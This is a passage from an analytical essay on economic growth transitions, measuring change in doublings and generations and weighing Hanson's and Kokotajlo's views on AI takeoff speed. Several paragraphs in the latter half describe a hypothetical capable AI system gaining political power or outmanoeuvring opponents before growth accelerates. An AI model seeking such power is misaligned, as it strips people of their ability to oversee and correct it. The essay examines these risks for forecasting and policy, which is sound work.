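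The evidence on adoption is mixed. AI reached a level of use in two years that took the internet about five, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), whereas electricity took more than 30 years to get from cities to farm households. The working paper on 139 countries also finds that adoption lags have declined. But *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites research suggesting that, although new technologies now reach other countries sooner, they may take longer to spread widely within them. It estimates that the world's lag behind American incomes, in years, has shrunk only from the high 60s to the low 60s. New technologies seem to arrive sooner as the economy speeds up, but their spread within countries seems to speed up much less.

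### Counting in generations

Measuring doubling times in generations makes the human delays easier to see. A generation here is 25 years, the figure DeLong (2026) uses in *Theories of Economic History III* even for human ancestors of 700,000 years ago. Generation length has varied, but apparently much less and more slowly than economic growth has. *Different historical generation intervals in human populations* estimates it from Neanderthal DNA in modern people and finds that it differed between populations, seemingly for tens of thousands of years.

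| Economy | Doubling time | Generations per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 9,200 |
| Farming | 900 years | 36 |
| Industry, in Hanson's round figure | 15 years | 0.6 |
| World economy growing at 3% | 23 years | 0.9 |

With an old-doubling ratio of 0.2, a transition out of farming lasts about seven generations. Today, a transition with the same ratio would last less than a fifth of a generation, which is a small part of one career.

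The number of years a change takes affects how people can adjust to it. If careers last 40 years, the workforce turned over more than four times between 1730 and 1903, so young people choosing different work from their parents could account for much of the adjustment. Over five years, only about one worker in eight would retire, and most of the others would have to change jobs or methods in mid-career.

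People already live with far more change per generation than their ancestors did. *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* (DeLong, 2026) gives rates of technological progress per century, which the table converts to rates per generation.

| Period | Progress per century | Progress per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 800 | less than 3% | less than 1% |
| 800–1600 | 8% | 2% |
| 1600–1775 | 20% | 5% |
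| 1775–1875 | 80% | 16% |
| Since 1875 | 640% | 65% |

On these figures, a generation now normally sees about four times as much change as one did during the Industrial Revolution. So either people's capacity to adjust has grown, or it was never close to its limit. Either way, it is hard to argue that people can't handle more change than they do now just because earlier generations saw less.

### Hanson's use of generations per doubling

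In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson counts generations for a different purpose, to consider whether the first group to adopt a new growth mode could take over the world. He argues that first movers have gained less each time. At most a few thousand early humans became the ancestors of everyone alive. The first farmers had a much smaller advantage, and Hanson estimates that industrialising first multiplied Western Europeans' relative number of descendants by less than 2.5.

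One explanation he offers is that a doubling now spans fewer generations. Suppose first movers keep their lead for a fifth of a doubling, and during that time have 10% more surviving children per generation than their rivals. If the economy doubles every 900 years, the lead lasts seven generations and the group doubles in size relative to its rivals. If the economy doubles every 15 years, the lead lasts an eighth of a generation and the group gains about 1%.

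Hanson's other explanations are that people now share information more easily and that economies depend more on one another. He considers these trends more robust because the first explanation depends on the length of a generation. This matters for AI because a machine worker's equivalent of a generation is the time needed to copy or retrain it, which might be hours or months, so a doubling could again span many generations. The number of descendants is also a narrow measure of advantage, and Hanson acknowledges that Western Europe gained more in output than in population.

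A doubling would also seem longer to a faster mind. In Hanson's later work on emulated brains, a typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. If the economy doubled every month, such a mind would experience about 83 years between doublings. Its world could seem more stable to it than ours does to us, but an ordinary person would have only a month to adjust to each doubling.

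### Is output the right thing to double?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could come before output accelerates. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and any surge in growth, but one could follow much sooner than the other. Faster growth may require new factories and AI cheap enough to fill millions of jobs, while a single very capable system might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival states might also keep their best systems off the market, so that output barely changed.

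Kokotajlo uses European conquest as his historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output still seemed to be on its old trend. Anyone who waited for world growth to accelerate before resisting them would have acted too late.

One critic replied that growth was already unusual by then, at least in Britain, where population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution supports his view less than he had thought. This doesn't undermine his main argument, which depends on the difference in delays rather than on the precedent.

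He also describes how the four-to-one test could be wrong in both directions. If companies take years to deploy each advance, people could watch AI improve and learn from its early failures while growth stayed normal, and then growth could jump from 3% a year to 300%. This would count as fast under the test even though people had plenty of warning. Alternatively, a single huge system that costs $10,000 for each hour of its own thinking could outmanoeuvre its opponents soon after its release. It would be too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output might double over four years before it doubled in one, and the takeoff would count as slow.

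Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by whether smaller failures give warning first, how seriously people take the risk and how many projects share the lead. These are harder to measure than output, but they bear more directly on whether anyone can respond. He accepts that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates. His objection is therefore strongest against using output as a warning. It matters less for comparing eras, because the aim there is to describe how economies grew, and no better measure covers both prehistory and the present.

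### Which questions need which unit

Comparing eras requires measuring time in doublings, because the number of years alone doesn't show whether a change was abrupt or gradual. The industrial change took 173 years, and it looks abrupt because a farming economy would normally have grown by only about 14% in that time.

Years are the right unit for measuring how much time people have to respond, because people still have to pass laws, retrain and build safeguards. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a faster transition probably has higher costs, as some economists argue was the case for workers when Chinese imports surged. It also warns that regulators, courts and democratic procedures may lag behind, and that political elites could use a temporary rise in their power to capture these institutions.

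Crawford is more hopeful, because AI could also help people follow events, understand the law and check the work of other AI systems. That help would shorten some responses, but only where people were willing to rely on it. If voters wanted human legislators and judges to make the final decisions, those decisions would still take as long as people need to make them.

Planning also depends on the time between the first reliable sign of a transition and the last date when a response would still work, which is different from the length of the transition. Kokotajlo argues that this last date may come before growth accelerates at all. Even if it came later, growth figures would provide little warning. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson expects output to be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, if the change is as gradual as the one to industry.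 A government that takes four years to pass and enforce a law would then have to start while growth still looked ordinary to have the law in force by the time output was doubling annually.
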